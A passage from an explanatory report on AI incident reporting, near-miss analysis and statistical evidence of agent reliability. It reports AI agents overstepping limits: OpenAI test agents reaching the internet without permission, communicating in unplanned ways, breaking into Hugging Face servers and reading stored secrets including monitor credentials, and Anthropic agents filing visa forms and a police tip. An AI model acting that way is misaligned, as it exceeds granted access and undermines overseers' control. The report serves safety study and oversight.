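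None of the three laws appears to have required Anthropic to report the police tip or the visa forms, since nobody was hurt. The laws also wouldn't require the company behind the payment agent to report a customer's lost savings, unless it had developed a very large model. Other laws, such as those on banking, might apply. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the New York law for defining its scope by the resources used to train a model. They argue that an agent's autonomy, its tools and the place where it works would be better guides to risk. They also note that a developer can't observe what people do with a model whose weights anyone can download, so others in the supply chain would also have to report.

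The deadlines don't limit how long detection can take. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. If the police tip had qualified under a 72-hour rule, the ten weeks before Anthropic found it would not have counted toward the deadline. Anthropic then took a week or two to notify the police, which would have been too long under New York's limit but probably acceptable under California's. Hoefer recommends recording the times of an event, its detection and its notification separately. A regulator with all three dates can distinguish a company that hides incidents from one that can't find them.

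At the federal level, the White House said on 9 October that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

### A common definition of incident and near miss

A week later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence", the current administration's term. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, through "significant uninstructed actions", breaks or gets round the limits its operator set on its task or the measures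 meant to keep people in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

A control near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An event therefore becomes an incident when the agent breaks through a limit, which may happen well before anyone is harmed. By this definition, the visa forms look like a control incident, even though the State Department processed none of them.

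"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions among its examples, so it covers the payment agent if the agent sends money without such an instruction. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an email and the agent follows it, the attack is the primary cause, and the guidance does not treat the payment as a control incident. Separating the two cases helps engineers because the fixes differ, but a company estimating its residual risk has to add them together because the customer loses the same amount either way.

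"Significant" is harder to apply because the guidance leaves a common severity scale to future work and advises each organisation to set its own criteria. One company may therefore log an event that another ignores, and the number of incidents a company reports will depend as much on its criteria as on its agents. An earlier academic paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition counts near misses as incidents.

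The guidance sets out ten practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several address the losses described above, advising companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report events, check that their monitors work, and keep evidence. The guidance also advises companies to strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists the division of duties between developers, deployers and users as one of the matters that still need clarifying. For the payment agent, the model's supplier might see an odd pattern across many customers, but only the payment company would know that a particular transfer was wrong.

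GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed stronger rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published a month before the guidance. Companies would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to plan repairs. Somebody would then check that the repairs had been made and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

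The case for including near misses is strong, but if the reporting threshold is low, regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook important ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make.

### How near misses stretch a thin record

Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than severe events. Accidents that damage a nuclear reactor's core, like severe AI incidents, are far too rare to give a useful rate. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an accident precursor programme, which estimates how close each reported fault came to causing core damage.

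Power plants must send the commission a report when certain things go wrong. Analysts enter the event into a mathematical model of the plant, marking the failed equipment as failed and leaving everything else at its usual chance of failing. The model then gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission put the probability of core damage at about six in a thousand.

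The probabilities can be added together:

expected accidents = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

where each p is the chance that one near miss would have become an accident. Dividing the sum by the exposure gives an estimated rate, even if no accident has occurred.

The payment company could use the same method. Suppose the agent handles 12 million tasks in a year and no unauthorised payment goes through. The logs record ten large unauthorised payments that got past both automatic checks before a human reviewer stopped them. When the company tested its reviewers by planting false payments among the real ones, they missed 5% of the false ones. One payment too small for human review also got past both checks, but the customer happened to see it and cancelled it before it cleared. Customers catch such payments in time in about half of cases.

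large payments: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

small payment: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

expected unauthorised payments = 1.0 in 12 million tasks

So a year with no losses was partly luck. If the same eleven near misses happened again, the chance of no loss would be 0.95^10 × 0.5, or about 30%. The calculation also shows where to spend money. The single small payment contributed as much to the total as the ten large ones, because only a customer's alertness prevented a loss.

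The estimate depends on the accuracy of the conditional probabilities. If reviewers missed 15% when busy, it would double to two payments a year, and the reviewers could still easily have caught all ten. The large and small payments here take different routes, so their risks can be added. If some near misses had stopped early on a route and others later on the same route, adding them all would count the same danger twice and overstate the risk. The sum also leaves out any route on which nobody noticed a near miss.

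Nuclear analysts have a detailed model of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. An AI company rarely has either. It can measure how often its reviewers miss planted payments, but it would struggle to estimate how likely a model that tried one forbidden action was to try a worse one. For many AI near misses, the evidence may support only a rough ranking by how many safeguards were left. With no near misses at all, the company has to rely on statistical bounds based on the amount of failure-free use.

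### How people misread near misses

People can also take a near miss as good news because the system coped. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

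In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms. Both groups accepted the 40% figure, but those who knew about the earlier storms felt safer with it.

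Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants took more risk because they had come to think storms were less dangerous. A lower estimate does not explain their choice, because they had been given the probability and did not revise it. When nobody knows how dangerous storms are, surviving several is evidence that they are less dangerous than feared, and taking more risk could be sensible. Engineers who work with AI agents seldom have such a probability, so in their case it is harder to tell learning from complacency. Answering a questionnaire about space missions also differs from an engineer's daily work.

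Later experiments suggest a partial remedy. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became more cautious when a near miss was presented as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it was presented as one that did not happen. The payment company's log should therefore record what would have happened without the reviewer. An entry that reads "Customer would have lost $40,000; no other check remained" will probably reassure readers less than "Blocked by reviewer."

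The nuclear industry failed to learn from a near miss in the 1970s. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when much the same sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

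### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By then OpenAI had received several warnings.

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees wrote to senior executives that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. According to a New York Times report quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

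In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating in unplanned ways and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. Later that month, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also entered OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that these secrets included credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert.

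OpenAI has accepted that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. The qualification about hindsight is partly fair, because staff who handle alerts see many that come to nothing, and we can't judge the decision of 27 June without knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless. But the May observation was already a control incident by the definition that NIST, the NSA and CISA later published, because the agents had crossed a limit on their access. If the staff on call in June had known about it and treated it as a control incident, they would have been dealing with a repeat. The record needed to connect the two events existed inside one company, and no legal or commercial obstacle prevented staff from sharing it.

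How this breach was classified also mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. A security repair would close the route the agents had used, but the later explanation suggests that training also contributed. OpenAI found that in some training runs it had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools did not work.

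The reporting laws had little effect. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Constantin points out that EU rules may not cover the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI used it only internally. The public learned what had happened mostly from voluntary disclosures. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation the same week. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the unplanned communication and about 700 in the attack.

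Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's account includes none of the staff's reasoning and, unlike METR's, almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. The staff's reasoning on 27 June would be among the most useful things to know for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than its findings.

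### How records change safeguards

The breach led OpenAI to pause some work on its models and delay a release. OpenAI promises in its report to tighten network restrictions, monitor the models' written reasoning more, and set up a central process for handling incidents that might have connected the warnings of May and June. It also says that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched some safeguards off for the test to measure what the models could do without them. Any estimate of residual risk that assumed those safeguards were running would have been wrong for this test.

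Other developers searched their own logs, which is how Anthropic found its security incidents, including one that had gone unnoticed since January. The search that followed the visa forms and the police tip led Anthropic to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. Like a spending cap, this prevents actions that nobody has thought to forbid. Anthropic is also changing its training, though it claims only that this will make such behaviour less likely.

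The details that make an incident report useful to engineers can also hurt the company that wrote it. A candid account sets out what failed, who knew and when, which Hoefer observes is just what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Two days before OpenAI published its technical report, the press reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents. Marcus expects any lawsuit to make heavy use of the employees' ignored warnings. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude from this that staff should put fewer worries in writing, which would leave the next investigation with less evidence.

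One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences of what they report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* discusses both this and penalties for companies that misreport deliberately or through negligence. American aviation has had a similar scheme since 1976. Pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator will generally not punish a pilot who reports within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes.

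The comparison is imperfect because the aviation scheme mainly protects individuals who made a slip, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect companies, some of whose failures result from a decision to save time. If the safe harbour covered the failure as well as the report, a company could avoid paying for harm by reporting it, and its customers would bear the loss. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims prove the same facts with logs and witnesses. That would work only if companies had to keep the logs, which is one reason to adopt GovAI's proposal on preserving data along with its safe harbour.

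California has taken a smaller step by exempting incident reports from its public records law. The exemption reduces embarrassment but doesn't stop a court from demanding the underlying documents. It also means other developers will learn from the reports only through the state's anonymised annual summaries.

CSET recommends combining mandatory reports of defined incidents with voluntary reports and a channel for the public to report incidents, and having an independent agency investigate significant cases. If companies had to report every event of a clearly defined type along with their exposure, regulators could calculate a rate, although undetected events would still be missing. Voluntary reports can't give a rate because nobody knows what share of events people choose to report, and NASA warns users of its aviation reports about this. But voluntary reports are better at revealing causes,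 including those that mandatory forms have no field for.

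## How much a record without failures can prove

If the payment agent handles a million tasks and nobody finds an unauthorised payment or a near miss, dividing failures by tasks gives a failure rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. The million clean tasks are still evidence that failures are rare, because an agent that failed often would probably have failed by now. Statisticians use this reasoning to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

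### The rule of three

Suppose each task has the same small chance p of an unauthorised payment, and the tasks are independent. The chance that n tasks in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

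In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons, who may have seen no disasters only because they have done few operations. They credited it to Hanley and used it for samples of more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

If the payment agent completes one million tasks in a month without an unauthorised payment, the upper bound on its failure rate is three per million, so the true rate could still be about three unauthorised payments a month. A stricter bound requires a much longer record without failures.

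| Clean tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at a million tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 1 month |
| 12 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 year |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 25 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 250 years |

The 95% means that if the rate were as high as three unauthorised payments a month, only one month in twenty would be clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. If the agent made one unauthorised payment a month on average, 37% of months would be clean, so a single clean month is little help in telling that agent from one that never makes them.

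The bound also holds only if the company would have noticed a failure. In the earlier example, customers complained about only six of 12 unauthorised payments. If the company learns of failures only through complaints, and customers report only half of them, the bound for a month without complaints rises from three unauthorised payments to six. If one such payment later turns up in the logs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

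Adding up several bounds causes the opposite error. Suppose the company tracks ten kinds of failure and sees none of them in a million tasks. Each kind has a bound of three per million, so the bounds add up to 30 per million. But applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives a bound of only three per million, because there were no failures of any kind. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes that combining these bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

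### How long a clean run will last

The company may be more interested in whether next month will also be free of failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian inference to answer this kind of question. The method starts with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each possible failure rate before any testing. Updating the prior with the evidence produces a posterior, which gives more weight than the prior did to rates that fit the evidence well.

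To represent ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. At rate λ, the chance of running for time t₀ without a failure is e^(−λt₀). Weighting each rate by that chance, and scaling the weights so that they total 1, gives the posterior:

t₀ e^(−λt₀)

The chance of running for a further time t at rate λ is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives the chance of a further clean run:

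∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has an even chance of running for the same time again. After one clean month, the payment agent has a 50% chance of a second, but only one chance in 13 of a clean year. After a clean year, the chance of another clean month is 12 in 13, or 92%.

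The limits of a failure-free record are a serious problem for systems that must almost never fail. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Someone with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability would need to see it run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

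In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion without using a prior. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

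Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut one program's chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

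Some systems can be tested much faster than people use them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 months instead of a million years. A company can similarly run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once against a simulated bank. If each simulated task cost one cent, three billion tasks would cost $30 million, which is expensive but more realistic than waiting 250 years.

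In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about 20 years and acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. What these tests can prove is still limited, because the simulated conditions may be unrealistic or the program that marks the results may be wrong. If the marking program can't detect that a payment to a cloned supplier account is fraudulent, it will pass that payment however many times the company runs the test. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that other writers had credited them with fixed numerical limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can practically collect.

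### How much the starting assumption matters

The even-chance result depends on the prior chosen to represent ignorance. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of repeating a clean run from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini also tried a prior meant to let the data "speak for themselves", but with no failures in the data it gives no usable prediction. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have been recorded. With many failures, the choice of prior would hardly matter, because the data would outweigh it.

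Most companies aren't wholly ignorant about their own systems anyway. Suppose the payment company wants to show that its agent makes fewer than one unauthorised payment per million tasks. Its engineers aimed for one per 100 million and have some confidence that they succeeded. To keep the sums simple, assume that the agent either meets the goal exactly or is just over the limit. A clean month has a 99% chance if the agent meets the goal and a 37% chance if it is just over the limit. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

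new odds = old odds × (0.99 ÷ 0.37) ≈ old odds × 2.7

If the engineers were 90% confident before the month without failures, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1, which is 96% confidence. If they were 50% confident, the same month raises their confidence to 73%, and if they were 10% confident, to 23%.

Real beliefs cover more than two possible rates, and few people could defend an exact probability for each. Conservative Bayesian inference does not require them. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the agent meets its goal", and the method finds the prior consistent with that statement that gives the lowest final confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that, when there have been no failures, this worst-case prior puts all the "safe" probability exactly at the goal and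 all the rest just above the limit, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. Those are the two rates in the payment example, so 96%, 73% and 23% are already the conservative answers.

By the same formula, the company needs about 750,000 tasks without a failure to reach 95% confidence if it starts out 90% confident, and 5.2 million if it starts out 10% confident. The rule of three gives three million regardless of starting confidence.

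The method reduces the dependence on the prior to one number, but somebody still has to justify that number. The company might point to its earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who started from ignorance should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. But under the rule of three, confirming that an earlier agent had met a goal of one failure in 100 million tasks would take 300 million tasks without a failure. A young company can't have eight such records, so its 90% would rest mainly on engineering judgement.

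A strong claim from a short test always depends on a prior belief that was already nearly as strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. With the prior they examine, the observer must have believed before the test that the chance was 46%.

If the only prior statement is about the goal, conservative inference also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the system runs without failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one question can give an optimistic answer to another, so an assessor can't work it out once and reuse it. *The Role of Informative Priors* rejects deliberate caution altogether, arguing that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations.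 That objection is good when a company is choosing which of two safeguards to buy, since exaggerating one risk more than the other could lead it to choose the wrong one. It is weaker when the company is deciding whether to release a product, because customers bear the consequences of an optimistic error.

### The case of self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. Americans have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. With the more exact rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives:

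3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

Zhao and colleagues reworked the problem with conservative Bayesian inference, using a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. A developer who was 90% confident of having met that goal would need only 69 million miles without a death, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the distance needed to support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles from roughly 190 million miles to 3.9 billion. After a death, the worst-case prior is one in which a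 safe car is almost perfect, so the death counts heavily against the car being safe.

Ten years after the RAND report, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, has driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock required. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives a total of 271 million miles without a driver, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) puts the current pace at 50 million a quarter. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires miles without a death, and the total doesn't show whether Waymo's miles meet that condition. It also assumes that the car doesn't change, but developers keep updating theirs.

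Crashes are common enough that measuring their rate doesn't require a bound. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and puts the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with 1,026 expected for human drivers. Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

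These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has similar results. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be chance. But the average may hide differences between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

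So Waymo now has good evidence about crashes and much less about deaths. Human drivers would be expected to have about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a RAND calculation that it would take about five billion miles to show that driverless cars have a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. At Waymo's current pace, that would take about 25 years. The 2026 figures don't refute Kalra and Paddock, because they were asking what a developer could prove before release. Waymo collected its driverless miles on public roads, so other road users were exposed to the risk while it gathered the evidence.

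### Why AI records go stale

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it, under the conditions that system met. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts tests towards a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. For AI agents, this rule could disqualify most of the record several times a year. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon, released on the 18th of that month, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Customers did not have to adopt all four, but if the payment company had switched each time, it would have had roughly half a million tasks on each model before the next one arrived. Half a million clean tasks give an upper bound of six failures per million, and the count would restart with each new model.

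Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of the old version's evidence a developer can keep if the new version is probably no worse. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If the developer is 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. The old version needed fewer because it started with 90% prior confidence in its design, while the case for the new one depends on a weaker comparison with its predecessor.

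A developer who has changed one line of code might defend a figure of 99%. That figure is much harder to defend for a new language model, because training can change the model's behaviour on any kind of task.

The conditions can also change while the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car tested in winter and then used in summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this case, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without failures count as much as about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping. That ratio applies only under the paper's assumptions, and the paper leaves software changes for later work. An AI agent's software and conditions often change at the same time. For example, the supplier may update the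 model in the same month that the company opens the service to business customers and fraudsters discover a new trick.

Even within one version, a million tasks may amount to far fewer independent trials. Suppose the agent's tasks come in batches of 100 similar ones, and a fault that affects one task in a batch affects them all. The clean month then counts as only 10,000 independent trials, one per batch. The rule of three gives an upper limit of three bad batches a month, which is 300 unauthorised payments instead of three.

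Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several reasons why software failures cluster. Similar inputs may arrive together, conditions may keep getting harder, or one error may corrupt the program's memory and cause more. The last could happen to an AI agent that carries notes from one task to the next. Salako and Zhao found that assuming failures are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a reliability claim too optimistic. They also found cases where a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A long run without failures can mean that failures are rare, or that they come in long clusters and the first cluster hasn't started. A few isolated failures would be evidence against clusters.

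Records are also less useful if they leave out detail. The payment company's log might count a wrongly blocked payment and a wrongly sent one equally as "errors", though the second is much worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. It shows that when the log omits the type of failure, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The type can be difficult to fill in afterwards. If the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what would have happened without braking. The same is true of a payment that the company's checks blocked.

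### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A log normally contains one attempt at each task, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, so it may sometimes fail a task that it passed once. Repeating the task can reveal this risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's output shows a particular bad behaviour. They can estimate it by running the prompt many times or, if the behaviour is producing a specific text, calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 would pass most single tests, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

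The danger in a large deployment comes mostly from the few worst prompts, so the method looks only at the ten highest probabilities in the test. It converts each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

It then fits a straight line between the scores and how rare they are:

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here 1/n is the fraction of prompts that score at least that high, and a and b come from the test data. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, justifies this. It predicts that the highest values of many quantities follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line here.

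Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst one in 1,000 has 10^−4. Looking at ten times as many prompts has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. On the fitted line, every further factor of ten shrinks it by another third:

worst in 10,000: 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%

worst in 100,000: 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%

worst in a million: 10^−1.19, or about 6.5%

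Running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly not have triggered the behaviour. But a month of a million prompts is forecast to include one that triggers it about 6.5% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models released in 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.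 It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In a smaller but more realistic trial, the researchers ran prompts repeatedly and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of dangerous information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would elicit that information in more than half of attempts. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although a model's answers may not match its behavior as an agent.

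A forecast within a factor of ten is much better than a clean record that gives no sign of danger. But it depends on assumptions that could easily fail for the payment agent. The most important assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume this throughout, but point out that attackers may adapt to the model. If fraudsters invent a kind of message that the test didn't include, the forecast will be based on the wrong set of prompts.

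The line may also bend. It is fitted to ten data points, which vary from one test to another, and a small test may contain no example of the worst kind of prompt. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to extend further, but they haven't compared a forecast with results from billions of prompts. Going from 1,000 tests to the payment company's million tasks in one month would reach the limit of the tested range, and a year's tasks would exceed it.

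The probability of an agent's action is also harder to measure than that of a sentence. An unauthorised payment may follow dozens of steps and several replies from other software, so the company can't read its probability directly from the model. It would have to run the whole task repeatedly in a simulated bank, and observing even a few failures at a probability of 10^−4 takes tens of thousands of runs. The method also forecasts only behaviours that somebody has named and can recognise, so other techniques are needed to estimate how many types of failure remain undiscovered.

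Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the method to live use, by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far. The payment company could copy its riskiest customer tasks into the simulated bank and run each one many times whenever the supplier changes the model. These tasks would match current use better than invented ones. The company would also learn something about the new model within days, instead of waiting months for another record without failures.

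## What adversarial testing adds to the record

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make a system fail. Within a week, they may find a failure that customers would encounter once in ten years, or a kind of failure that isn't in the risk register. But testers behave differently from customers, so the test results don't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

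### A campaign from start to finish

The payment company first chooses which harms to look for. Some come from its risk register, such as unauthorised payments and leaked addresses. The list should also cover foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that methods for anticipating it are immature and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

For each harm, the company writes down in advance what counts as a failure. "The agent sends money the customer did not authorise, even if the bank later recovers it" is a usable definition, while "unsafe behaviour" leaves too much to the grader's judgement. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined ten prompts that other researchers had used to test whether models break rules on political activity. Answering would have clearly violated OpenAI's policy for only one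 of the ten.

The company then chooses testers, and what they find depends on what they know. A fraud investigator and a programmer will try different approaches, and so will people who speak different languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test in which one model gave no unsafe answers in English but some in every other language tried. An automatic grader labelled the answers, and nobody had checked its accuracy in those languages. Even so, a team that tested only in English would have reported no unsafe answers.

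The testers work on a copy of the agent connected to a simulated bank. The copy must have no route to the real bank, because Anthropic's visa forms reached a government website after a practice page failed to load. Testers probe the complete system to see what a customer would face, and each safeguard separately to see how much the system depends on it.

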